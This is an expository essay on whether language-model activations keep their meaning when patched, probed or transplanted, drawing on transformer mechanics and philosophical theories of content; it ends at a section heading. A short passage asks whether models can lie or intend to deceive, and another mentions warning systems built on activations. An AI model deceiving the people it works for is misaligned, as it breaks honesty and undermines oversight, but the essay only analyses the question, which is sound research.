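# The meaning of neural activations outside their context

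## What it means to take an activation out of its context

An activation is a list of numbers that a neural network computes at one point while processing one input. In a language model, every layer produces one list for each small piece of the text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain trained networks by studying their internal parts, treat these lists as evidence. They may conclude from a single activation that a model has recognised a landmark, or that it represents a statement as false. Such conclusions assume that the same numbers would mean roughly the same thing in another sentence or another task. Researchers don't yet know how far this assumption holds.

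### How a transformer produces an activation

Most current language models are transformers, an architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for instance, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Each token becomes a vector, called its embedding, which a stack of layers then revises. In each layer, attention brings in information from other token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately.

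Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there. If $h_0$ is the embedding at some position, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the vectors that attention and the MLP add at layer $k$, then the state after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k).$$

This running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that every layer reads from and writes to, where whatever one layer writes stays unless a later layer deletes it. After the last layer, the network turns the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

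Attention needs a closer look, because it is where one position affects another. From the residual stream at each position, the network computes three further vectors by multiplying with learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query at position $t$ with the key at position $j$, divided by a constant, gives a score $s_{tj}$. The softmax function converts the scores into weights that sum to one:

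$$w_{tj} = \frac{e^{s_{tj}}}{\sum_{i \le t} e^{s_{ti}}}.$$

The network then multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the results, multiplies the sum by one more matrix, and writes the output into the stream at position $t$. A mask blocks later positions, so each position receives information only from itself and earlier text. A layer runs several such attention heads in parallel, each with its own matrices.

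An activation halfway up the stack therefore no longer represents just one word. In "The Eiffel Tower is in", the state at "Tower" can contain information that attention copied from "Eiffel". Elhage and colleagues avoid the older name "embedding" for these vectors partly because they believe some dimensions of the residual stream are often reserved for information about other tokens.

In one sense, an activation's trace of earlier text is complete. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost never give the same final-layer vector at their last token. Their proof relies on the network being a very smooth function of its weights, which means that two prompts give the same vector either at every setting of the weights or only on a set of settings with zero volume. A single setting that gives them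 different vectors rules out the first possibility, and neither random initialisation nor ordinary training lands on a set of zero volume. The same group compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no identical vectors in any model or layer. They also rebuilt 20-token prompts exactly from the states of GPT-2 Small, an early open model. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a different search on the same model and recovered 97.5 percent of 200 ten-token prompts without an error.

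Both recoveries used the states at all positions and worked through the text token by token. Recovering a whole prompt from one vector is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues left finding an efficient method to later work. Their theorem also guarantees only that two vectors differ, however slightly. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart. A sufficiently precise measurement could identify the text from a difference that small, but later parts of the network may or may not respond to it.

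### Reading, moving and removing

Researchers do several different things with activations, and discussions of what an activation "means" often run them together.

Reading an activation means using an outside tool to turn the vector into something a person can interpret, without changing the network's run. One such tool is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech or a statement's truth, from activations. Another is the logit lens, which applies the network's last step to an intermediate vector to produce a ranking of tokens.

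Moving an activation, usually called activation patching or transplanting, means copying it from one run of a model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. The researcher picks two similar prompts that differ in one key fact, such as "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in", then runs the first and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the second prompt, overwriting some of its activations with the saved ones, and checks whether the scores for "Paris" and "Rome" have shifted. The experiment can detect only what differs between the two prompts. If the first prompt is instead "Il Colosseo è dentro", the landmark stays the same and the language changes, so the transplant locates where the model keeps track of the language.

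Removal, or ablation, needs only one prompt. The researcher sets an activation to zero, or to its average over a dataset, and checks which behaviour breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly better because zero has no special meaning in the network. Steering also changes the activation in place, by adding a chosen vector to push behaviour in some direction.

Reading an activation and copying it into another prompt can give different results. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the logit lens is applied to the layer-20 state at "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, and it ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. Copying that state into the same layer of "The Colosseum is in the city of" changes the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris", not to the top-ranked "France". This may be partly because the second prompt ends with "in the city of".

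Transplants and removals can also give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a small circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that receives both produces "Prize". If a researcher replaces either input with activations from random words, the completion fails, so both are necessary. But if the researcher moves only the head's output into a run on random words, the circuit doesn't produce "Prize", because "Peace" is missing there. This failed transplant doesn't show that the head's output was unrelated to "Nobel".

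### Vehicle, content and use

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the physical or numerical state that does the representing, from its content, which is what that state represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for both, sometimes for a direction among a model's activations and sometimes for what is represented, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A transplant preserves the vehicle, because the researcher copies it number for number. The experiment is supposed to find out whether the content is preserved too. The answer partly depends on what gives a vehicle its content, and philosophical theories differ on that.

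Even the simplest claims about what an activation means are hard to make without referring to other contexts. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts. In their view, one may need the rest of the sentence to tell which concept an instance of "bank" expresses, but the concept of a financial institution should stay fairly stable wherever it appears. So saying that an activation carries a concept, in this sense, also makes a claim about activations in other sentences.

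A weaker claim is that some information is decodable, meaning that an outside decoder can predict it from the activation, whether or not the network uses it. Probes establish decodability, but Barez and colleagues stress that they do not in general show what role the information has in the computation. If every prompt produces its own vector, as in the theorem about distinct prompts, then a powerful enough decoder could recover any property of the prompt, including the number of times the letter "e" occurs in it. Nikolaou and colleagues take this result as a sound basis for probing, since a probe's failure cannot be due to missing information. But the result also makes a probe's success less informative, and its significance depends on how simple the probe was and whether the network uses the information it found.

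The philosopher Harding holds that a pattern of activations represents something only if the system uses the information it carries to perform the task at hand. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects to tying representation to a particular task, because attributions of content would then lose generality and some of their explanatory power. The disagreement matters when an activation is transplanted into a different task. On Harding's criterion, the activation could stop representing something even though its values are unchanged, whereas on the rival view the change of task would not by itself determine whether it still represents that thing.

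A state's content is portable if the state keeps it after being moved to another context and later processing uses it there in the same way. Content that can be decoded both before and after the move is not necessarily portable. A visible effect on the output is also not enough if it differs in kind from the effect the state had in its original context.

### Two ways in which context matters

"Context" here means everything besides the activation that affects how the network produces it or what the network does with it: the other tokens, the other activations, the task and the weights applied to it. A source context $c$ yields an activation $h = f(c)$, and the later computation yields an output $y = g(h, c')$, where $c'$ is the context in which $h$ is used. In an ordinary run, $c$ and $c'$ belong to the same computation, but a transplant puts $h$ in a $c'$ from a different one.

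The dependence of $f$ on context is easy to observe. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, studied words in different grammatical classes, such as "walk" as a noun and as a verb. They averaged a word's vectors over many sentences and split the average for word $i$ in class $c$ (here a grammatical class) into

$$M[i,c] = \mu + \alpha(i) + \beta(c) + \gamma(i,c),$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\alpha$ belongs to the word in all its uses, $\beta$ belongs to the class, and $\gamma$ is whatever remains for this word in this class. If the vector for the verb "walk" were simply "walk" plus "verb", $\gamma$ would be zero. In six pretrained transformers it was consistently present, and it grew from layer to layer. There is a shared part as well, so context does not remake the vector from nothing. Averaging over sentences also hides whatever a single sentence contributes,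 which means that the split probably understates how much an individual activation owes to its surroundings.

The dependence of $g$ on context is less obvious, and one line of arithmetic is enough to show it. Suppose a researcher moves a key, together with its value, into another run, where it scores 2 against the query. Two other keys compete with it, and both score 0. The moved key receives the weight

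$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^0 + e^0} = \frac{e^2}{e^2+2} \approx 0.79.$$

Now leave the moved key, its value and the query exactly as they are, and let the rivals score 4 and 0:

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^4 + e^0} \approx 0.12.$$

The vector and its score are the same, but it contributes less than a sixth of what it did before because its neighbours have changed.

Within a single attention step, the head still writes the same value in the same direction, only less strongly, so the content may still be intact. But the MLP that follows is not linear, and a weaker contribution can have no effect on some of its units. Suppose one unit computes $\max(0, x - 0.5)$, where $x$ is the contribution of the moved value. The unit outputs 0.29 when $x$ is 0.79, and 0 when $x$ is 0.12.

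*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that when scores stay within fixed bounds, every item's weight must shrink roughly in proportion to $1/n$ as the number of items $n$ grows. Real models show this dilution. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to name the one document in its prompt that answers a query. A mask keeps each document's tokens from attending to any other document, so a document's keys and values are the same whatever else the prompt contains. Yet as the researchers added documents, the correct document's share of the attention output at layer 19 fell from 0.91 to 0.01. Dilution at that layer may not explain the whole fall, because the query's own state also attends to the extra documents in earlier layers. Still, individual heads continued to give the correct document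 the highest score more often than the model named it. Someone who looked at the right head could therefore have recovered much of the information that the model's answer failed to reflect.

### The question in precise form

Whether an activation keeps its meaning outside its context depends on which contexts are considered, what reads the activation, and how much of the meaning must survive. Two prompts built on the same template cover a narrow range of contexts, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching results don't show how a model behaves on prompts the researcher didn't test. The reader might be a probe with its own weights, the next layer of the same network, or a second network, and one of these may be able to use an activation that another cannot. Meaning may also be preserved only in part. A transplanted activation can shift an answer part of the way, and Williams and colleagues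 cite a proposal that internal states are more or less belief-like depending on how well they meet several requirements.

Different uses of activations place different requirements on them. A warning system that flags suspicious activity needs a signal that stays reliable on the inputs it will receive, even if the network doesn't use that signal. The claim that a particular vector is the model's belief that Paris is in France is much stronger, because it requires the vector to have a content that the network itself uses in a recognisably similar way across many tasks and phrasings.

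Evidence on how much of this holds comes from several fields. Philosophers have argued about what determines content and whether a single belief can be singled out at all. Theorists have studied small networks, and neuroscientists have recorded and reactivated living neurons. Researchers have studied language models by moving activations between prompts, using probes, having models describe activations in words, and auditing working systems.

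## Philosophical theories of what fixes content

*Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of methods for reading and steering language models, lists several common assumptions that critics have challenged, including that a concept has the same representation in every context. Williams and colleagues list possible sources of a vector's content: its relations to inputs, outputs, training examples, or other vectors. Philosophers have defended versions of most of these, but nearly all of them were writing about words or about human and animal minds. Applying their views to a transplanted activation extends those views to a case that most of these philosophers never considered.

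### Words and sentences

In *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884), the German logician Gottlob Frege asked what number words mean. Nobody can point at the number three, and Frege thought that people who looked for the meaning of "three" by itself would end up with a mental picture. He advised asking for a word's meaning only in the context of a sentence, a rule now called the context principle. Cariani (2017), in *A Context Principle for the 21st Century*, quotes four statements of the principle from Frege's book that don't quite agree. In two of them, Frege claims that words have meaning only within a sentence, while the one in his closing summary is about how to explain a word's meaning.

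If words had no meaning outside sentences, Cariani suggests, they would be like musical notes. A G sharp is a dominant only relative to a scale or chord, so it makes no sense to ask whether an isolated G sharp is one. An activation that worked like this would mean nothing in a saved file and would take on whatever meaning the next prompt gave it. But Cariani doubts that Frege meant this, since anyone can sensibly ask what the name "Michelle Obama" means. On a weaker reading, a word's meaning is what it contributes to the sentences that contain it. That contribution could be the same in thousands of sentences, but nobody can fully explain it without mentioning sentences.

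The context principle seems to conflict with compositionality, the principle that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its parts determine what the whole means. Compositionality is the usual explanation of how people understand sentences they have never heard before. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), the context principle actually conflicts with a stronger claim, that sentences have their meanings because of what their words mean. Even if words were meaningful only because they occur in sentences, a function could still map the word meanings and the structure to the sentence meaning.

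But compositionality doesn't guarantee that a part means the same thing in every context. The philosopher John Searle pointed out that cutting grass is a different kind of act from cutting a cake. The encyclopedia's author accepts this but keeps compositionality by letting neighbouring words influence what "cut" means on each occasion. The phrase then gets its meaning from the adjusted meanings of its parts. Similarly, a network could have perfectly systematic rules of combination and still have states that contribute something different next to each new neighbour.

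The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Compositionality* discusses the sentence "I saw a crane pick up a steel beam", where the last words show that the crane is a machine. In a transformer that reads from left to right, the attention mask blocks later positions, so the activation at "crane" is numerically identical if the sentence continues "pick up a small fish" instead. Any disambiguation happens at later positions. So either the activation at "crane" has an undecided content in both sentences, or its content depends on text that had no part in producing it.

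On a very strong version of the context principle, the meaning of any one sentence containing a word determines what the word means. The Stanford entry shows why this is incompatible with most standard theories of meaning. Suppose the meaning of a sentence is the set of possible situations in which it is true. Then "It is raining or it is not raining" and "It is snowing or it is not snowing" have the same meaning, because both are true in every possible situation. That meaning therefore can't determine whether the sentence contains "raining" or "snowing". Relying on a transplant into a single prompt can have the same weakness, because many different activations might lead to the same answer there.

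### Causes and the problem of error

Another family of theories explains a state's content by its causes. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), the philosopher Fred Dretske based content on reliable correlation. Smoke carries information about fire because fires reliably produce it, and a brain state might carry information about dogs in the same way.

Causal theories of content have trouble explaining error. *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (Fodor, 1984) explained that if a belief has its truth condition because that condition causes it, then the condition holds whenever the cause operates, so false beliefs seem impossible. Dretske's solution was a learning period, in which a teacher makes sure that an internal structure develops in response to the right information. Once the structure has its meaning, other things can trigger it, and it is then false.

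But this leaves what philosophers call the disjunction problem. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) give the example of a state that is normally triggered by dogs but also by a horse in poor light. The problem is to explain why the state means "dog" rather than "dog, or horse in poor light". The longer description covers the causes better, and on that description the state is never wrong. The learning period doesn't obviously help, because a horse in poor light would have triggered the state then too, if one had appeared.

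Fodor's later solution, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* dates to 1987, was asymmetric dependence. The state means "dog" because horses trigger it only because dogs do, while dogs would trigger it even if horses never did. Philosophers still dispute whether this works. A blog post, *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, recounts a conversation with three philosophers connected with Rutgers University who thought nobody had properly solved the problem. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, adds that such theories have difficulty with states that are wrong in the same way every time. For example, if objects turned out to have no colours, colour experience would be consistently mistaken.

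What a transplanted state means depends on the version of the theory. In an ordinary run, the state at "Tower" occurs because the earlier text mentioned the Eiffel Tower. When a researcher copies that state into a prompt about the Colosseum, it still correlates with the source prompt, because copying is very reliable, but not with the text around it. A theory based on each occurrence's own correlations would therefore imply that the copy is about the source prompt. A theory that assigns content to types of state, through a learning period or asymmetric dependence, gives the more natural result that the copy still means what such states usually mean and is false of its new prompt. Fodor's condition plausibly holds, since researchers copy the state because text about the Eiffel Tower produces it, and that text would produce it even if no one copied it. However, the copy would then keep its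 content even if every later layer ignored it, so this is a weak sense of keeping a meaning.

### The system that uses the state

Dretske later proposed that content depends on functions as well as correlations. Feser (2010) retells his example of a faulty doorbell that rings when nobody is there. We still take the ringing to mean that someone has pushed the button, because the doorbell's function is to signal that. People give doorbells their function, but Dretske suggested that biological needs could create functions without anyone intending them.

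His example was a kind of marine bacterium that contains tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, these magnets pull the bacterium toward magnetic north and therefore downward, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill it. If someone carries the bacterium to the southern hemisphere, the same magnets lead it up to the surface. Nothing inside the bacterium has changed, which raises the question of whether its state now misrepresents where the safe water is or still correctly represents magnetic north.

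Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) is a founding text of teleosemantics, named from the Greek for "purpose". Millikan argued that a state's content depends on its consumer, the system that uses the state. In *Teleosemantics*, David Papineau explains her idea with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys, which run into trees at a leopard alarm, look up at an eagle alarm and look down at a snake alarm. A call's truth condition is the circumstance in which the listeners' response would help them survive. On this view, the bacterium's relocated magnets give a false signal, since it needs oxygen-free water. But Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, notes that followers of Karen Neander's version of teleosemantics usually don't count it as misrepresentation when the only problem is an unsuitable environment.

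Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler played recorded alarm calls to monkeys when no predator was present, and the monkeys responded as they would have to real alarms. This was a kind of transplant, because the calls had a new cause and new surroundings but the same consumers. Copying an activation into the same layer of the same network is similar, because the weights that process it are the ones that normally process such states. On Millikan's view, the activation's content should survive the copying and usually be false. The content should also survive if the consumer fails to respond because competing signals are stronger, just as an alarm call keeps its meaning when a monkey fails to hear it.

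When an activation is moved to a different layer, a second language model, or a probe, the new reader uses it in a way that reflects its own training. On Millikan's view, someone who trains a probe to extract truth values has created a new consumer, which may give the activation a different content.

Donald Davidson's story of Swampman raises a well-known difficulty for theories based on history. Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact duplicate of a person. The duplicate has no evolutionary past, so on classical teleosemantics its brain states have no content, even though they work exactly as the original's do. Landau and Keren report that Nicholas Shea, a philosopher of cognitive science, replies that Swampman's states would acquire content once it had learned from feedback and developed stable patterns of success. Training gives language models such a history. But as Harding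 observes, they go through several training stages with different objectives, and it is unclear whether learning a task from examples in the prompt counts as the right kind of history. A state transplanted into a task that exists only in the prompt may have no settled function there.

### Roles and structures

For defenders of conceptual role semantics, a state has its content because of how it interacts with perceptions, other states and actions. Ned Block set out the case in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (1986). The idea is easiest to see in something small, and Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, work through a circuit that compares two pairs. Suppose that one pair consists of shapes and the other of faces. The variable $B_1$ is 1 if the shapes match, $B_2$ is 1 if the faces match, and the output is

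$$C = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } B_1 = B_2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The circuit thus checks whether the two pairs are both matched or both mismatched. Given what the inputs stand for, $B_2$ represents that the faces match because of its place in the circuit.

Suppose we copy $B_2 = 1$ from a run with two smiling faces into a run with a smile and a frown, where $B_2$ was 0. The output changes from 0 to 1 if the shapes in the second run match, and from 1 to 0 if they don't. The copied value means "the faces match" in both cases, because its role in the circuit is the same. So when a transplanted activation changes the answer in opposite directions in two prompts, this doesn't show that its content has changed.

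A state's "role" can mean everything it would do in combination with every possible set of neighbours. Copying an activation within one network can't change its role in this sense, because the weights are the same. "Role" can also mean what the state actually does in a particular run, which copying almost always changes. Block's kind of theory needs something closer to the first sense, since a belief keeps its content even when nobody draws a conclusion from it.

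In a neural network, we must also ask which numbers play the role. Geiger and colleagues give a hand-built network in which two hidden units together stand in for $B_2$. With $x_3$ and $x_4$ as the inputs for the faces, the units compute $\max(0, x_3 - x_4)$ and $\max(0, x_4 - x_3)$, and their values are equal only when the faces match. Neither unit represents the match by itself. If a researcher copies the value of only one unit from a run with mismatched faces into a run with the opposite mismatch, the pair can become (1, 1), which no input produces. In a network that had learned the task from data, Geiger and a different group of co-authors could not find the circuit's variables in any set of neurons and had to rotate the space of activations first. A direction in that space may play the role, and transplanting individual neurons would then not transfer the value along that direction intact.

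Structural theories compare representation to a map. A dot on a map stands for a particular street corner because its distances from the other dots match distances in the city. Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) counts such a correspondence as one source of content, alongside correlation, if the system uses it. *Representation in large language models* gives the example of a map of Toronto, which is still a map of Toronto even if someone holds it the wrong way round and keeps getting lost. The map also carries information about the ink supply at the factory that printed it, but it doesn't represent the ink supply, because nobody uses that information to navigate.

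On this view, an activation copied into another run of the same network keeps its content, even if the new text is about something else, because the activation space that gives it that content hasn't changed. If the same vector is put into a second network, it keeps its content only if the two networks' activation spaces are laid out the same way around it, or if someone has worked out how to convert one space to the other.

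### Moving the thinker instead of the state

In the best-known arguments about content and context, the inner state stays the same while its surroundings change. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, a person on Earth and a duplicate on Twin Earth both say "water". Putnam concluded that the first refers to H₂O and the second to XYZ, even though everything relevant in their heads is the same.

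Tyler Burge reached a similar conclusion in 1979 with a thought experiment that varies only how other people speak. A man worries that he has arthritis in his thigh, but he is wrong because arthritis affects only joints. If the same man had grown up in a community that also used "arthritis" for other rheumatic ailments, his worry might have been correct, and according to Burge it would have been a different thought.

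In 1988 Burge discussed cases, now known as slow switching, in which someone is actually moved from one environment to another. Suppose a traveller is taken to Twin Earth without noticing. At first, the traveller's thoughts using the word "water" are still about H₂O, and many of them are false of the local liquid. After enough time among Twin Earth's lakes and speakers, new thoughts using the same word are about the local liquid, XYZ. The traveller notices no change. Paul Boghossian used the case to argue that people in this position couldn't tell by introspection which thought they were having.

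A later example of Boghossian's, from 1992, comes closer to a transplant. Peter once saw the tenor Pavarotti swimming in Lake Taupo, in New Zealand. Years after being switched to Twin Earth without noticing, he hears Twin Earth's Pavarotti sing, and concludes the next day that this singer once swam in Lake Taupo. Each premise is true of the man it is about, and the inference looks valid to Peter, but it combines a memory about one man with a perception of another. An activation copied from one run into another also ends up among states with a different origin, and nothing in the network marks where the activation came from.

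If one accepts the intuitions behind these cases, they show that the same vehicle can have different contents, but not that transplanting an activation changes its content. Putnam and Burge changed the outside world and kept all the inner relations fixed, whereas a researcher who copies an activation usually keeps the network's training history and changes the internal states around the activation. In slow switching, content changes only after a long period of interaction with a new environment. A transplant typically lasts for a single run, so by that reasoning the copied state would still have its old content when the run ended.

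### A rule that stays the same while the reference changes

One can accept Putnam's conclusion and still say that the twins have something in common. In *Demonstratives*, which circulated from 1977, David Kaplan distinguished two kinds of meaning in words such as "I". The word's character is a rule that determines its referent in each context, in this case "the person speaking". Its content in a context is the referent the rule gives there. When Anna and Ben both say "I am hungry", their words have the same character but different contents.

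Fodor proposed something similar for thought in *Psychosemantics* (1987). A state's narrow content is a function from contexts to truth conditions. For the thought that water is wet, call the function $n$:

$$n(\text{Earth}) = \text{H}_2\text{O is wet}, \qquad n(\text{Twin Earth}) = \text{XYZ is wet}.$$

The twins' thoughts share $n$ but have different truth conditions. A transplanted activation could likewise keep its rule while its reference changed, in which case it would keep only part of its meaning.

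It also affects how to interpret an experiment. Suppose a researcher copies the activation at "She" from "Anna lives in Oslo. She speaks" into "Maria lives in Lima. She speaks". If the activation contains information about Anna or Oslo, the model should be more likely to answer "Norwegian". If it contains only a rule, such as "the woman just mentioned", later attention will apply the rule to the new prompt and pick out Maria, and the answer will still be "Spanish". The copying then appears to have had no effect, although the activation works just as it did in the original prompt. To detect the rule, the researcher would have to replace an activation that contains a different rule, for instance by copying the activation at "former" over the one at "latter". If the copied activation contains a rule, the model should then pick out whichever person the new prompt mentions first.

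The Stanford entry describes a wide range of opinion on how many words depend on context for their meaning. Some philosophers limit context-dependence to a handful of words, such as "I", "here" and "now", while others, including Searle, extend it to nearly all words.

There is a danger of making the middle answer true by definition. Let $g(h, c')$ again be the output when activation $h$ is used in context $c'$. Then every activation has a function

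$$n_h(c') = g(h, c'),$$

and copying $h$ always preserves it, even if $h$ is random noise. The encyclopedia reports a parallel result by Wlodek Zadrozny, who showed that any assignment of meanings to strings can be made compositional by replacing the old meanings with suitable functions. It is doubtful that such functions deserve to be called meanings. Claiming that an activation has kept its rule is interesting only if the rule is short enough to state and correct in contexts that nobody used to find it. Fodor himself had given up on narrow content by the mid-1990s.

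### Does every relation count?

Holists argue that all of a state's relations to other states help fix its content. A belief that something is a cat, for example, is connected to beliefs about animals, about mice, and perhaps about a childhood neighbour, and holists count all of these connections. They start from the premise that some relations fix content. They add a claim that many philosophers took from W. V. Quine, that no principled line separates connections that belong to a concept's meaning from connections that merely reflect what someone happens to believe. Without such a line, either every relation matters or none does, and since some do, all of them must.

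Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore attacked this reasoning in *Holism* (1992). No two people have exactly the same beliefs, so if every relation counted, no two people would ever share a concept. They couldn't even disagree about cats, because each would be talking about something else. A person also couldn't keep a concept after learning a new fact. Fodor and Lepore also argued that roles don't combine the way meanings do. Someone may believe that brown cows are dangerous without believing that brown things or cows in general are dangerous, so the role of "brown cow" doesn't follow from the roles of its parts.

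The usual reply is that people need only similar contents, not identical ones. Paul Churchland developed it for neural networks, where a concept is a point in a space of activations and similar concepts are nearby points. Fodor and Lepore answered that points in two spaces can be compared only if the spaces have the same dimensions, so the reply still requires something to be identical. One way around this is to compare distances within each network, which doesn't require the dimensions of the two networks to correspond. Landau and Keren describe a current version, kernel alignment, which tests whether pairs of inputs that are close together in one network are also close together in the other.

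Supporters of the Platonic representation hypothesis found that such alignment increases as models grow. Landau and Keren object that a similar arrangement doesn't settle what any of the states is about, which is the disjunction problem again. They also cite a 2026 analysis in which Gröger and others proved that the number of accidental correlations grows with the size of the models. When Gröger's group corrected for this, much of the reported alignment disappeared, though some more local similarity remained. The reply to Fodor and Lepore is still available, but the similarity it relies on is smaller than it first seemed.

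If holism counts the relations a state could enter into, an activation can keep its content when transplanted into another run of the same network, because all of those relations are the same in every run. Strict holism would, however, rule out shared contents between two networks, or between one network before and after further training.

### Three tests for a neural network

Harding took three conditions for representation that many rival theories share and turned them into experiments. The activations must carry information about a property, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for an activation to misrepresent the property. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) have since adopted these conditions in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* as the criteria for activations to count as representations.

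To test for information, a researcher trains a probe to predict the property and checks it on new inputs. If $Z$ is the property and $h$ the activation, the information that one carries about the other is

$$I(Z; h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h),$$

where $H(Z)$ measures the uncertainty about $Z$, and $H(Z \mid h)$ the uncertainty that remains once $h$ is known. The formula has an awkward consequence for anyone who wants to interpret one activation in isolation. If $h$ can take only a single value, learning it removes no uncertainty, and the information is zero. For Harding, the primary carrier of information is therefore the whole pattern of activations across the inputs of a task. A single vector is informative only as a member of that pattern, and relative to a way of decoding it.

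Testing whether a model uses information about a property requires an intervention. The researcher removes that information from the activation, leaves the rest unchanged, and checks whether performance worsens in the way expected without that information. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99 percent and "are" 1 percent. If the researcher has removed information about singular and plural, the two should move toward 50 percent each. If the probability instead shifted to "was" and "were" in the same 99-to-1 ratio, performance would also worsen, but this would suggest that the researcher had disturbed something else.

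To test for misrepresentation, the researcher corrects a suspected error and checks whether the model's output changes as expected. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model from Google, rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. The reason may be that BERT's activation represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activation to indicate a noun, while leaving everything else the same, should make the model more likely to accept the sentence.

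A transplant reverses this test by creating an error. When the Eiffel Tower state goes into the Colosseum prompt and the model answers "Paris", the state misrepresents the prompt it is in, and the answer is wrong in the corresponding way. This is good evidence that the state's content was preserved for this pair of prompts. A researcher would have to repeat all three tests for a different task, because Harding's criteria are relative to a task.

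The tests are limited because one vector carries information about many properties, and no researcher can check that an intervention has changed only the intended one. Where two properties can't be separated, Harding allows that there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent. The third condition is also open to dispute. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that follows their circuit except for one mismatched pair, which it treats as a match. It seems natural to say that the network misrepresents that pair, but one could also describe a more complicated circuit that includes the exception, which the network follows without error. Preferring the simpler description means accepting that simplicity, or some tendency of the larger system to correct the mistake, helps determine content. *Representation in large language models* avoids the issue by giving four sufficient conditions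 for representation, none of which requires that error be possible.

### What the theories predict

| What fixes content | The state moves to another prompt in the same network | A different network or decoder reads the state |
|---|---|---|
| The whole it occurs in (literal context principle) | It takes on new content | It has no content until it is part of a new whole |
| What normally causes states of its type | It keeps its content, and may be false of the new prompt | It keeps its content, whatever the reader does |
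| What its consumer needs to be true | It keeps its content if the same later computation uses it | Its content depends on what the new reader learned to do |
| Its role among other states | It keeps its content if "role" covers everything it could do | Its content is at best similar |
| Its place in a structure that the system uses | It keeps its content if the structure is still in use | It keeps its content only if the structures match |
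| A rule from contexts to referents | It keeps the rule, and the referent may change | It keeps the rule only if the reader applies it |

Two researchers could agree on every measurement from a transplant and still disagree about whether the content survived, if one thinks content depends on a state's causes and the other thinks it depends on the state's use. More data wouldn't settle that disagreement. But experiments are needed to find out whether a particular network's later layers treat a copied state like one the network produced itself, in how many contexts they do so, and whether the network has separate states that can be moved one at a time. The theories based on consumers, roles and structures all depend on such facts.

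## Arguments about identifying a single belief or intention

Even if philosophers agreed on what determines content, a researcher who knew an activation's content still wouldn't know what the model believes. If an activation represents the proposition that the bridge is closed, the model might believe that proposition, suppose it for the sake of argument, quote it, deny it, or attribute it to a character in a story. Philosophers call belief, desire, intention and supposition propositional attitudes because someone can have any of them toward the same proposition.

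### One proposition, many attitudes

Attitudes to the same proposition differ mainly in what they lead to. A driver who believes that a bridge is closed takes another road, while one who wants it closed may write to the council. A driver who only supposes that it is closed can work out how long the detour would be and then cross the bridge as usual. Someone who thinks Maya believes the bridge is closed will expect her to take the detour. All of these people, and a driver who denies that the bridge is closed, have the same proposition in mind.

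In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) applies this distinction to neural networks. If a researcher finds that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a system, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition still isn't enough, because a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal.

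In a transformer, the activation at a single position may not contain enough information to identify the attitude toward a proposition. "The bridge is closed, so turn left" asserts that the bridge is closed, while "The bridge is closed, Maya thinks" attributes that belief to Maya. As with "crane" in the sentence about the steel beam, the activation at "closed" doesn't depend on the words that follow, so it can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

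Accusations of lying raise the same problem. On a common definition, people lie when they assert something they believe to be false and intend to deceive. Williams and colleagues therefore suggest that philosophy could help answer whether current models have the cognitive states that lying requires. Finding a vector that represents a false proposition doesn't show that the model believes the proposition is false or intends to deceive anyone.

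### Dennett's older brother in Cleveland

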